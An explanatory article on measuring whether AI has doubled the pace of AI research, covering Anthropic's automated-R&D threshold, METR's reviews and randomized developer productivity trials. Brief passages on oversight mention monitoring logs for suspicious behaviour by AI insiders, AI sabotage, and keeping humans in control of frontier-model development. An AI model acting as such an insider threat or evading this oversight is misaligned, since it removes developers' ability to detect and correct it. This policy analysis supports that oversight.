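# Can AI double the speed of AI research? The evidence, and why longer tasks are not the same as autonomous research

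## What doubling the speed of AI research means

AI research and development is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. Researchers gather data, devise training methods, run experiments and occasionally train a large new model. The leading AI companies now use their own models for a growing part of this work. In 1964, the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion" because it could design better machines. The process of machines designing better machines is now usually called recursive self-improvement.

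The best-known attempt so far to measure the acceleration of AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR's staff look at internal data. They estimated, with wide uncertainty, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. People tend to shorten this to "AI has doubled the speed of AI research". That sentence combines a speed, a comparison with the past and a claim about causes, and evidence for one of these may not establish the others.

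### From a question to a trained model

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments (including writing the code), running them, and analysing the results.

A hypothetical researcher suspects that a language model would learn mathematics better if its training data held more worked solutions. She has a dozen other ideas, so she first has to decide that this one deserves the next few weeks. Then she designs a test, choosing how large a model to train, what share of worked solutions to try, and which exam to score the models on. She writes the code, collects the solutions and fixes the bugs. The experiment might involve training six small models for several days on a cluster of chips, while she occasionally checks that none has crashed. When the scores come in, she has to judge whether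 the difference is real or due to chance. She can then drop the idea, repeat the test with a larger model, or propose the new data mixture for the company's next big model. That model is trained in one large run that combines many such findings.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, about 10% of it on final training runs. It puts the share at 23% for MiniMax and 12% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. Most of the rest went to running experiments, generating training data with models, and developing models that the companies never released. The final run's share of the actual calculation is probably somewhat higher than its share of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

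Human work in AI research divides roughly into two jobs. Research scientists form hypotheses, choose among ideas, allocate computing power and interpret unexpected results; research engineers write code, keep experiments running, find bugs and build datasets. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction in its report on a July 2025 workshop with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. At the time of the workshop, AI seemed to help most with engineering, above all with coding. It also helps more with some engineering tasks than others. In the internal measurements behind OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve finished models.

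AI research draws on four inputs: researchers' labour, computing power for experiments, computing power for large training runs, and data. Agents mostly add labour. They can also add data. One company employee at the workshop described using internal AI tools to make around a thousand new practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. Agents do not add chips, although better code may get more out of each one. If an agent codes ten experiments in the time one used to take, the company still has to run all ten on the same cluster. In a survey at OpenAI, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months.

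### Task speed-up, researcher uplift and pace of progress

People use "research speed" for at least three quantities, and the numbers for them can lie far apart.

Task speed-up is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. If a program takes ten hours to write without AI and one hour with it, the task speed-up is ten.

Researcher uplift is how many times more useful work a person does with AI than without it. It is usually smaller than the speedup on individual tasks, because nobody spends the whole week on the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes ten times faster, while the other half (reading, meetings, thinking about results) takes as long as before. A job that used to take one unit of time now takes 0.5 for the other work and 0.05 for the coding, so the whole job is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, times as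 fast. Even if the coding took no time at all, the job would be only twice as fast. As one part of a job gets faster, the slower parts take up more of the total time and limit the overall speedup, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

The pace of progress is how fast AI capabilities improve per unit of calendar time, on a stated measure. The acceleration factor is the current pace divided by the pace in some earlier period, so a factor of 2 means the pace has doubled. The pace depends on chips as well as people, because researchers have to wait for experiments to run. Suppose a finding takes a researcher ten weeks, five for her own work and five waiting for experiments. If AI makes coding ten times faster and this gives her an uplift of about 1.8, meaning she does her own work about 1.8 times as fast, her five weeks shrink to 2.75. The experiments still take five weeks, so the finding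 arrives after 7.75 weeks, and findings come about 1.3 times as fast.

The example is simplified, because real researchers start a second project while the first is running, and AI might help them design experiments that need fewer chips. But everyone's extra experiments compete for the same cluster, so the limit then applies to the whole company rather than to a single project. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, explains that researcher uplift at Anthropic could be above 2 even though the company put its overall speed-up well below 2, because overall speed depends on computing power as well as labour. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety group Redwood Research gives a best guess that staff working four times as fast would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast.

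The quantities also differed in METR's findings at Anthropic. Staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. The 12 comes from informal polls and interviews and may well be too high. Even if it were right, quoting it as the speedup of AI research would overstate that speedup by a factor of six.

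The researcher uplift of 1.8 applies only if researchers keep doing the same mix of work, but they do more coding once AI makes it faster. In a note from May 2026, METR (2026) therefore distinguishes three ways to calculate uplift. The first compares how long the tasks a person did before AI take with and without it. The second makes the same comparison for the tasks the person does now. The third compares the value of what the person gets done with and without AI.

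METR gives the example of a software engineer who used to spend an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed code changes), at an hour each. AI halves the time for a pull request, so the old list of tasks now takes six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33. But the engineer uses the spare time for more coding and now produces four documents and eight pull requests a day. Without AI, that list would have taken twelve hours, so the uplift measured on the new tasks is 1.5. The uplift in value lies between these two figures, depending on how well extra pull requests substitute for extra documents. METR tries a formula in which value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, which gives an uplift of 1.41.

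The choice of method hardly matters for a twofold speed-up, but it matters a great deal for larger ones. The last column below applies METR's formula to coding that becomes ten times faster, as in the researcher example.

| Uplift, if coding takes half the time before AI | Coding 2 times faster | Coding 5 times faster | Coding 10 times faster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measured on the old tasks | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.8 |
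| Measured in value | 1.41 | 2.24 | 3.2 |
| Measured on the new tasks | 1.5 | 3 | 5.5 |

So 1.8 is the low end for that researcher, and 5.5 is what she might honestly report if asked how long her present week's work would have taken her without AI. The second number overstates AI's benefit, since she does part of that work only because AI made it quick. METR calls such work a "Cadillac task" when it is worth much less than the time it would have taken without AI. The ordering in the table also depends on people spending their time where it does the most good and knowing how much AI helps them, and neither is safe to assume.

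"Four times as productive" is also ambiguous. Redwood Research distinguishes a company whose staff do everything four times as fast from one with four times as many equally skilled staff, and considers the extra staff much less useful than the extra speed. The share of work that AI does is even harder to convert into a speedup. A company where AI writes 90% of the code is not necessarily working ten times as fast.

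### The measure, the baseline and the counterfactual

Anyone who claims a doubling has to say what doubled and, if it was the pace of progress, how they measured capability. Chan and colleagues propose tracking how much computing power it takes to reach a fixed test score. If it takes half as much this year as last year, efficiency has doubled. METR relied heavily on an index that combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Benchmarks favour tasks with answers that a computer can check, which limits what one can conclude from them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, found a clear acceleration in several measures but cautioned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. METR's estimate covers "well-specified tasks" for the same reason. The pace of progress on those tasks could double while changing less for other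 abilities, such as picking a good research question.

The baseline is the earlier period that the present pace is compared with. Epoch AI dates the acceleration it found to around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024, which work through a problem at length before they answer. So progress had already sped up once before the period in dispute. Suppose an index rose by 5 points a year until early 2024, by 10 a year after that, and by 20 a year now. The present pace is twice the recent one and four times the older one, and a headline could accurately give either figure. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so its doubling comes on top of most of the earlier acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's safety policy has a similar safeguard, a threshold defined relative to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed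 much to the research.

Measuring AI's effect also requires estimating the counterfactual, which is how fast research would have gone over the same months without AI. A company's past pace is a poor substitute, because a company that doubled its pace may also have hired people, bought chips or found a better training method. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez gives METR's best guess that about 80% of the present speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI. If that means 80% of the added pace, and Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI would then be multiplying its speed by 2/1.2, or about 1.7, which is still a very large effect but less than a doubling.

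The opposite error is also possible. If the easy ideas are running out, progress would have slowed without AI. If an index kept rising by 10 points a year but would have risen by only 8 without AI, its chart would show a straight line even though AI was already making progress 25% faster.

Experimenters can measure AI's effect on single tasks by randomly allowing it on some and forbidding it on others. For anything bigger, such as a whole company, no one can observe what would have happened without AI, so researchers have to build a model or ask staff, whose estimates may not be accurate. METR (2026) surveyed users about the value AI added to their work and warned that there are reasons to be sceptical of such counterfactual answers. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that perceived and actual gains differ.

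### Long tasks and research decisions

The speed of research is different from how much of it AI can do without people. When assessing how much AI can do alone, it is easy to confuse the ability to complete longer tasks with the ability to do research autonomously.

Task continuity is how long a task an AI agent can complete without help once someone else has set the goal. Research autonomy is the ability to choose questions, plan tests, judge evidence, change course and deliver a sound result without a human making those decisions.

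Suppose an agent is given a program for training small models and told to make it run faster without changing its output. The agent edits the code, times the program, and keeps the edit only if the time drops. After three days and hundreds of attempts, the program runs 40% faster. The agent has worked for a long time without losing track of the task, but a person chose the program and the goal, and timing the program was enough to judge each attempt. The agent also had no reason to ask whether the company was about to abandon that kind of model, and no way to find out.

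Suppose an agent manages a small research budget and reviews a planned experiment to test whether a new data mixture improves exam scores. The expected gain is 0.2 points, and the plan allows for three training runs of each mixture. From old logs, the agent works out that two identical runs typically differ by about half a point through chance alone. Detecting the expected gain clearly would take around fifty runs of each mixture, which would cost more than the answer is worth, so the agent cancels the experiment and reassigns the chips to another question. This takes an hour, so it would hardly register on a test of how long an agent can work. But the agent has made a research decision without a human, and decisions of this kind save a laboratory weeks.

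Real systems also show that an AI can have one ability without the other, though less clearly. Rodriguez cites Anthropic's report that in late 2025 Claude could work by itself for more than 30 hours and build an entire chat application in the style of Slack. Slack already existed, so the goal was well known in advance. Chan and colleagues describe an early experiment from 2025 in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases better than human experts did. This task is short but takes a good deal of judgement. It still falls well short of autonomous research, because people supplied the ideas and the benchmarks.

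A serious research project lasts months, so an agent that could not keep working that long would never finish one, however good its judgement. Toner and colleagues list long tasks among the things AI would have to master before it could automate most of AI research. They list "messy" tasks separately. These have vague instructions, a lot of background to absorb, other people to deal with, or no clear test of success. Evaluations seldom include them because clean tasks are much easier to set and mark. Toner and colleagues also arrange research work as a ladder that runs from engineering to conducting experiments, proposing experiments, and setting the direction of a whole programme. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. An agent could therefore get much better at long tasks on the lower rungs while published scores gave little information about its ability on the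 upper ones.

### Why a doubling does not prove autonomy

AI could double the pace of progress even if people still make every research decision. Suppose these decisions take 30% of researchers' time, and AI makes the remaining 70% of their work ten times faster. If the mix of work stays the same, the uplift is 1/(0.3 + 0.07), or about 2.7. If researchers shift their time towards the work that AI has sped up, the kind of formula METR uses for value gives an uplift of 10 to the power 0.7, or about 5. Redwood Research's best guess is that overall AI progress would double at roughly that level. Other models require a larger uplift, and the 30% and tenfold figures are invented.

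An agent could also do research autonomously without speeding it up. It could choose its own questions and reach sound answers, but need so many chips that the company would have made more progress by using them for its human researchers' experiments.

Anthropic in late 2026 looks more like a company where AI assists researchers than one where AI does research on its own. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's finding that, according to staff, AI sped up research mainly by assisting people rather than through fully autonomous contributions. METR also saw some signs that the autonomous part would soon grow. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said in a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important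 contributions to model training on its own, and that the pace could by default rise further.

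## Anthropic's threshold for doubled progress

Anthropic wrote a doubling of the pace of progress into its safety rules months before METR estimated that one had happened. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI. It sets four thresholds at which AI requires stronger precautions. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by AI systems, and the fourth concerns automated research. Anthropic applies the fourth to AI research first, partly because fast progress there could quickly bring on all the other dangers.

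### The test in force since July 2026

Anthropic can cross the research threshold in two ways. The first is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. Such models would need to be close to autonomous in research, since some of those people decide what to investigate. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which could happen while people still make every research decision.

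Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since 8 July 2026, sets the conditions for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic must "observe or expect" that AI capabilities as a whole are improving at double a baseline rate. Automation of research or engineering must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff, more chips or a general rise in productivity. The trend must also seem likely to lead to greater acceleration if it continues.

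Progress has to be twice as fast as two baselines. The first is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. The second is the fastest rate it has observed without such help, sustained over at least three generations of models. The second baseline prevents the company from choosing an unusually slow period for the comparison.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together have the same effect as nine times the computing power. Two such years give a factor of 81, which has to be reached in one year if the rate doubles. If computing power still only triples in that year, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years. AI that speeds up only algorithmic progress therefore has to make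 it three times as fast to double the overall rate. Anthropic adds that doubling the rate of progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity.

### Earlier versions of the threshold

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. The lower level was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, and the upper level was the ability to dramatically speed up AI development. On 10 February 2026, the company decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) conceded that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

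Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Version 3.0 described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either doubling the rate of progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. In April the company said it meant the rate of progress, which is harder to double.

Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if AI only makes up for a shortage of easy ideas. In that case, capabilities would rise no faster than before, even though they would rise only half as fast without AI. Anthropic reasoned that the two effects might keep cancelling out, so that progress would stay steady instead of accelerating. The company wants the threshold to catch the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement" and admits that this has been hard to turn into a workable test.

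That choice fits the stated purpose, but it puts a company in this position below the threshold, even though half of the company's progress would come from AI and it might already have trouble following its own research.

### What crossing the line requires

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes a binary trigger in older versions of the policy. Past a certain threshold, Anthropic would stop training a model unless it could be certain the model was safe. The company dropped that pledge in the February rewrite, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe.

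For the research threshold, Anthropic now plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI. It also plans to fund unconventional security research and to assess its models' behaviour systematically, partly by examining their internal workings. It intends to become better at finding ways round its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do the same. It will publish risk reports on all of this and submit them to at least one outside expert with no conflict of interest.

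The policy also recommends tougher standards for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Under these standards, a developer at this threshold should be able to make a strong case that neither a hostile state nor its own chief executive could use its models to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can already make such a case, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, where a voluntary delay would probably be hardest. Anthropic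 says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

One firmer consequence is that Anthropic must complete a full external review of any risk report covering models past the threshold if it has redacted the report so heavily that outsiders cannot judge its conclusions. The reviewers must receive the report with little or no redaction, and they can publish their criticisms if they leave out confidential details.

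### The February and August risk reports

Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026. It argued there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed that argument in May and did not think the report adequately supported it. Anthropic had relied in part on an internal survey about how staff used the model. METR considered the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the questions poorly framed, and it had found in earlier research that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

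METR's other objection was that Anthropic's reasoning dealt mainly with full automation, and so overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could do all of it. The second route across the threshold is meant to cover this possibility.

METR nevertheless accepted that the risk was very low, because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself since the model's release and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. METR's updated review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, covers corrections that Anthropic was planning and still finds the support inadequate.

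By the next report, the estimate was much closer to the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) appeared in August and covered the company's models as of 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less definite in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2.

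METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. (A leading indicator is a measure that should change before the scores of finished models do.) METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2". Both descriptions fit 1.97, but readers who see "less than 2" would probably imagine a figure well below 2. The gap of 0.03 is far smaller than the error in any current estimate of this kind. METR's own estimate in November was about 2, and it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

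In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. So METR's main complaint was about how Anthropic had described an uncertain judgement, and it did not accuse the company of missing a clear crossing of the threshold.

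Anthropic published lower figures in the autumn. The system card (the technical document that accompanies a new model) for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and a later one for a Haiku model estimated it at about 1.7, according to thezvi. The 1.7 estimate rose to about 1.9 when METR included recent models that Anthropic had used internally but not released, so an estimate based only on public models would have placed the company further from the doubling threshold.

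### The securities filing of 10 November

The next judgment came in a document for investors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and US law requires companies doing so to describe the risks to their business. Zinner compares three versions of the relevant paragraph. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It had not yet designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

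The same amendment touched on research autonomy. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic did not expect at the time to be able to safely have Claude design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding. The company was considering a policy change to keep people in control of that work.

On 10 November the company announced in a second amendment that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. It also wrote that the model did not seem close to replacing all the company's researchers. Zinner considers the two statements compatible because the system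 card is about a single model, while the amendment is about where the company's research is heading.

In determining that it had met its threshold for doubled progress, Anthropic forecast a doubling that AI would plausibly have helped to cause. It did not claim that it had measured a doubling or that its AI now does research by itself. It also gave no sign that the other way to meet the threshold, full replacement of its researchers, was near.

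Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, and the filing contained little explanation. Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing the data and what meeting the threshold implied. Five days earlier, Sam McCandlish had promised an analysis of the speed of progress inside the company "in the coming weeks", including its position on the policy's thresholds. In the same statement, published by ETV Bharat, he defended the heavy redactions in METR's main assessment. He argued that revealing what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

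### Had Anthropic already crossed it?

On 6 November, Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already, judging by METR's public findings. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment at Anthropic and had not seen the unredacted text. A doubled pace of progress, with AI as the probable main cause, matches the threshold's two conditions as she summarises them. Four days later, Anthropic agreed that it had met the threshold, but based that conclusion on its forecasts.

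Her reading is plausible, but it depends on the baseline. METR's baseline runs to October 2025. The policy's baseline ends when AI began to contribute much, a date people can dispute. In August Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up it saw in 2025. If that is right, the faster pace of 2025 may belong in the baseline, which would make a doubling harder to reach.

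Suppose a company's score rose by 10 points a year until the end of 2024, rose by 14 in 2025, and is now rising by 22 a year. If AI caused the increase from 10 to 14, the baseline is 10 and the company has more than doubled its pace. If better training methods caused it, and the faster pace lasted for three model generations, the baseline is 14 and the current pace is only about 1.6 times as fast. Whether the company has doubled its pace therefore depends on a judgement about what caused the 2025 increase, even though the scores are the same in both cases.

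Cotra's reading faces a further difficulty because the policy also compares progress with the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help. If AI accounts for 80% of the added pace, as METR's best guess may imply, a company that has doubled its old pace is moving only about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI. At the same 80% share, it would have to reach about 2.7 times its old pace to pass. This is a strict reading of one clause, and the 80% is a subjective estimate, but it means that a measured doubling does not automatically satisfy the test.

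The February wording was simpler to check because it used a fixed baseline of 2018 to 2024. It was probably also easier to meet, because AI progress sped up in 2024 with the arrival of reasoning models. The present test is closer to what Anthropic cares about, which is whether AI is driving the acceleration, but it is much harder for outsiders to apply.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind use different thresholds from Anthropic's. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set a lower level at models that help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The upper level was either a superhuman AI research scientist or a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 had one level for AI that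 has substantially accelerated progress beyond historical rates, and another for AI that can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost. Both companies may have changed the wording since. OpenAI's fixed 2024 baseline is less open to dispute than Anthropic's, but a fivefold speed-up would give a much later warning than a twofold one.

### Observation and forecast

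Anthropic has a good reason to let expectations count. A finished model's test scores reflect research done months earlier, and the company acknowledges in the filing that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". If it waited for a clear trend in the scores, research would have been moving faster for some time before any new precautions began. External review adds to the delay. METR published its verdict on the July models on 5 November, almost four months after the date the report covered. In that time, a company working at twice its old pace would make progress that used to take more than seven months.

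The test sets no time limit on forecasts, so a doubling expected next month and one expected in three years would both seem to count. A company that believes AI will eventually automate research could therefore declare the threshold met very early. A company that wanted to avoid the consequences could say that its forecasts were too uncertain. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen some forecasts for future models, but Anthropic redacted them.

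When Anthropic wrote in its August report that AI had "not yet" doubled its speed, it was describing the present. Under the July wording, an estimate just below 2, together with an expectation of further acceleration, could already have been enough to meet the threshold. Whether the company should have declared the threshold met in the summer therefore depends partly on what it was forecasting at the time, which the calculation of 1.97 doesn't show.

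### Who decides

The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on each risk report and any development plans that follow from it. The officer, who is McCandlish according to Brinsa, also settles questions of interpretation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, receive the reports afterwards. Anthropic needs their approval only if its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' AI creates much of the same risk anyway.

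The chief executive and the officer, who apply the research threshold, also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves in consultation with the trust. Anthropic revised the threshold's wording in both April and July. Its published reasons are sensible, and nothing suggests that it rewrote the test to avoid failing it. But the choice between two reasonable wordings may decide whether the threshold is met.

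There are some checks on this. At least 200 employees see each risk report in full, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. The trust can also ask for an external review, though thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes with some disapproval that it had not done so for the August report. METR reviewed the report's section on automated research anyway and published a criticism, which is some evidence that outside review can work. But METR still had to rely on Anthropic's cooperation. Mother Jones reports in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) that companies decide whether to give groups like METR access, and judges this to be far from the independence expected of bank examiners.

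On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced two steps to slow the company down. To improve security and alignment, it would postpone the first main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable, with safety work exempt. Neither step is on the policy's list of plans for the research threshold. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the original training date or the new one, and that the company itself decides when the security work is good enough. The filing of 26 October mentioned a delay of more than a month, so Anthropic had decided on at least part of the postponement before it declared the threshold met.

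## Timed experiments with software developers

Experimenters measure task speed-up by timing similar work with and without AI, and the difficulty is deciding which tasks get AI. Developers who choose for themselves use it where they expect it to help, and those tasks may be easier. If a developer fixes ten small bugs with AI and does her three hardest jobs by hand, her AI-assisted tasks will be quicker on average even if AI saved her no time. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't has the same flaw, since those who use it may already be faster programmers.

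Randomly assigning whether a developer may use AI on each task makes the tasks with AI and the tasks without it equally hard on average. Any difference in time too large to be chance must then come from AI. The developer also has to define each task before it is assigned. Otherwise she might split one job into three when she has AI, which would make each task look quick.

METR ran a trial of this kind in 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial and gives reasons to distrust earlier results. Some earlier experiments timed artificial tasks. One team reported a 56% speed-up in writing a very basic web server, but models have probably seen many such servers in training. Other studies counted lines of code or pull requests in real workplaces and found 14% to 51% more with AI, but AI can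 also produce longer code for the same job.

### The trial of early 2025

METR recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and help improve. On average, they had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real jobs their project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and split up any that would take more than two hours. The developer then forecast how long each job would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for it.

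When AI was allowed, the developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each job took, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for.

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw difference in average times was 34%, but Becker and colleagues corrected for the AI tasks being slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. They measured the effect of allowing AI, whether or not developers used it. In the recordings they checked, developers did not use AI in about 16% of the tasks where it was allowed.

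The recordings also show that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The AI was unreliable, the projects were large and complicated, and the AI lacked information about their unwritten customs. The developers knew their projects so well that the AI could add little, and they slowed down more on the tasks they knew best. They were also too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help. The sample was too small to test these explanations one by one, so the evidence for them is suggestive at most.

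The slowdown is very weak evidence about the tools of late 2026. Even at the time, Becker and colleagues thought that AI might greatly speed up work on small new projects, and that more reliable models could reverse the result in the setting they had studied.

### Felt and measured speed

The more lasting result is that the developers misjudged how AI affected their speed. Before starting, they forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. That estimate implies a task speed-up of 1.25, but the measured speed-up was 0.84, a slowdown. Outside experts were even further off, with 34 economists predicting an average cut of 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38%.

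These developers could generally tell a long job from a short one, and their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which nobody experiences directly because nobody does the same job twice from scratch. In *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Davison quotes Nate Rush, who helped run the trial, as saying that the trial does not fully explain the gap. My guess is that the developers mistook less effort for less time, but the evidence is thin. Some found the work less tiring with AI, and their screens were idle for a somewhat larger share of the time.

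Developers can sincerely report being faster when they were actually slower. But the gap of about 40 percentage points comes from one group of 16 people, so it doesn't justify reducing every later estimate by the same amount.

### The second experiment

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents. Ten of the original developers came back and 47 new ones joined, from a wider range of projects, some small and young. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks. METR now paid developers $50 an hour, but the method was otherwise much the same.

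By February 2026 the experimenters had lost confidence in the design, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. METR (2026) still published the raw estimates, which the table shows with the time changes converted into speed-ups.

| Developers | Time with AI allowed | Confidence interval | Task speed-up (interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
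| First trial, all 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Second trial, 10 returning | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| Second trial, 47 new | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

Based on conversations with participants, METR's researchers think AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but they consider the data from their second trial very weak evidence of how much more. Taken at face value, the data rule out anything close to a doubling of speed and leave open whether AI helped at all.

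The main problem is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. Developers who expect the most from AI have the strongest reason to refuse. If they are right about how much it helps them, the experiment lost the developers with the largest gains, and its estimate is too low.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One developer described avoiding jobs that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has one job like that and nine others that each take two hours by hand, on which AI saves 5% of the time. If she submits only the nine, the experiment will show a saving of 5%. On all ten, AI would cut her time from 38 hours to 19.1. Leaving out one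 task can therefore hide the fact that AI makes her about twice as fast, provided that the guess of 20 hours is right and that she would really have done the job by hand.

The data provide some support for this. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample, but 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large saving before the coin flip. If bigger predictions go with bigger savings, the withheld tasks would have raised the average. The developer who gained most had a speed-up of 25%, which is still modest, though this figure also comes only from tasks that people were willing to submit.

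The pay cut probably made both kinds of selection worse, because an hour of tedious manual coding is easier to accept for $150 than for $50. The cut also makes the trials harder to compare, since some of the difference in results may come from who was willing to work at the lower rate.

Some developers were also less likely to finish a task when it was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. If developers give up on the longest tasks, the ones they complete without AI are the quicker ones, which again makes AI look less useful than it is.

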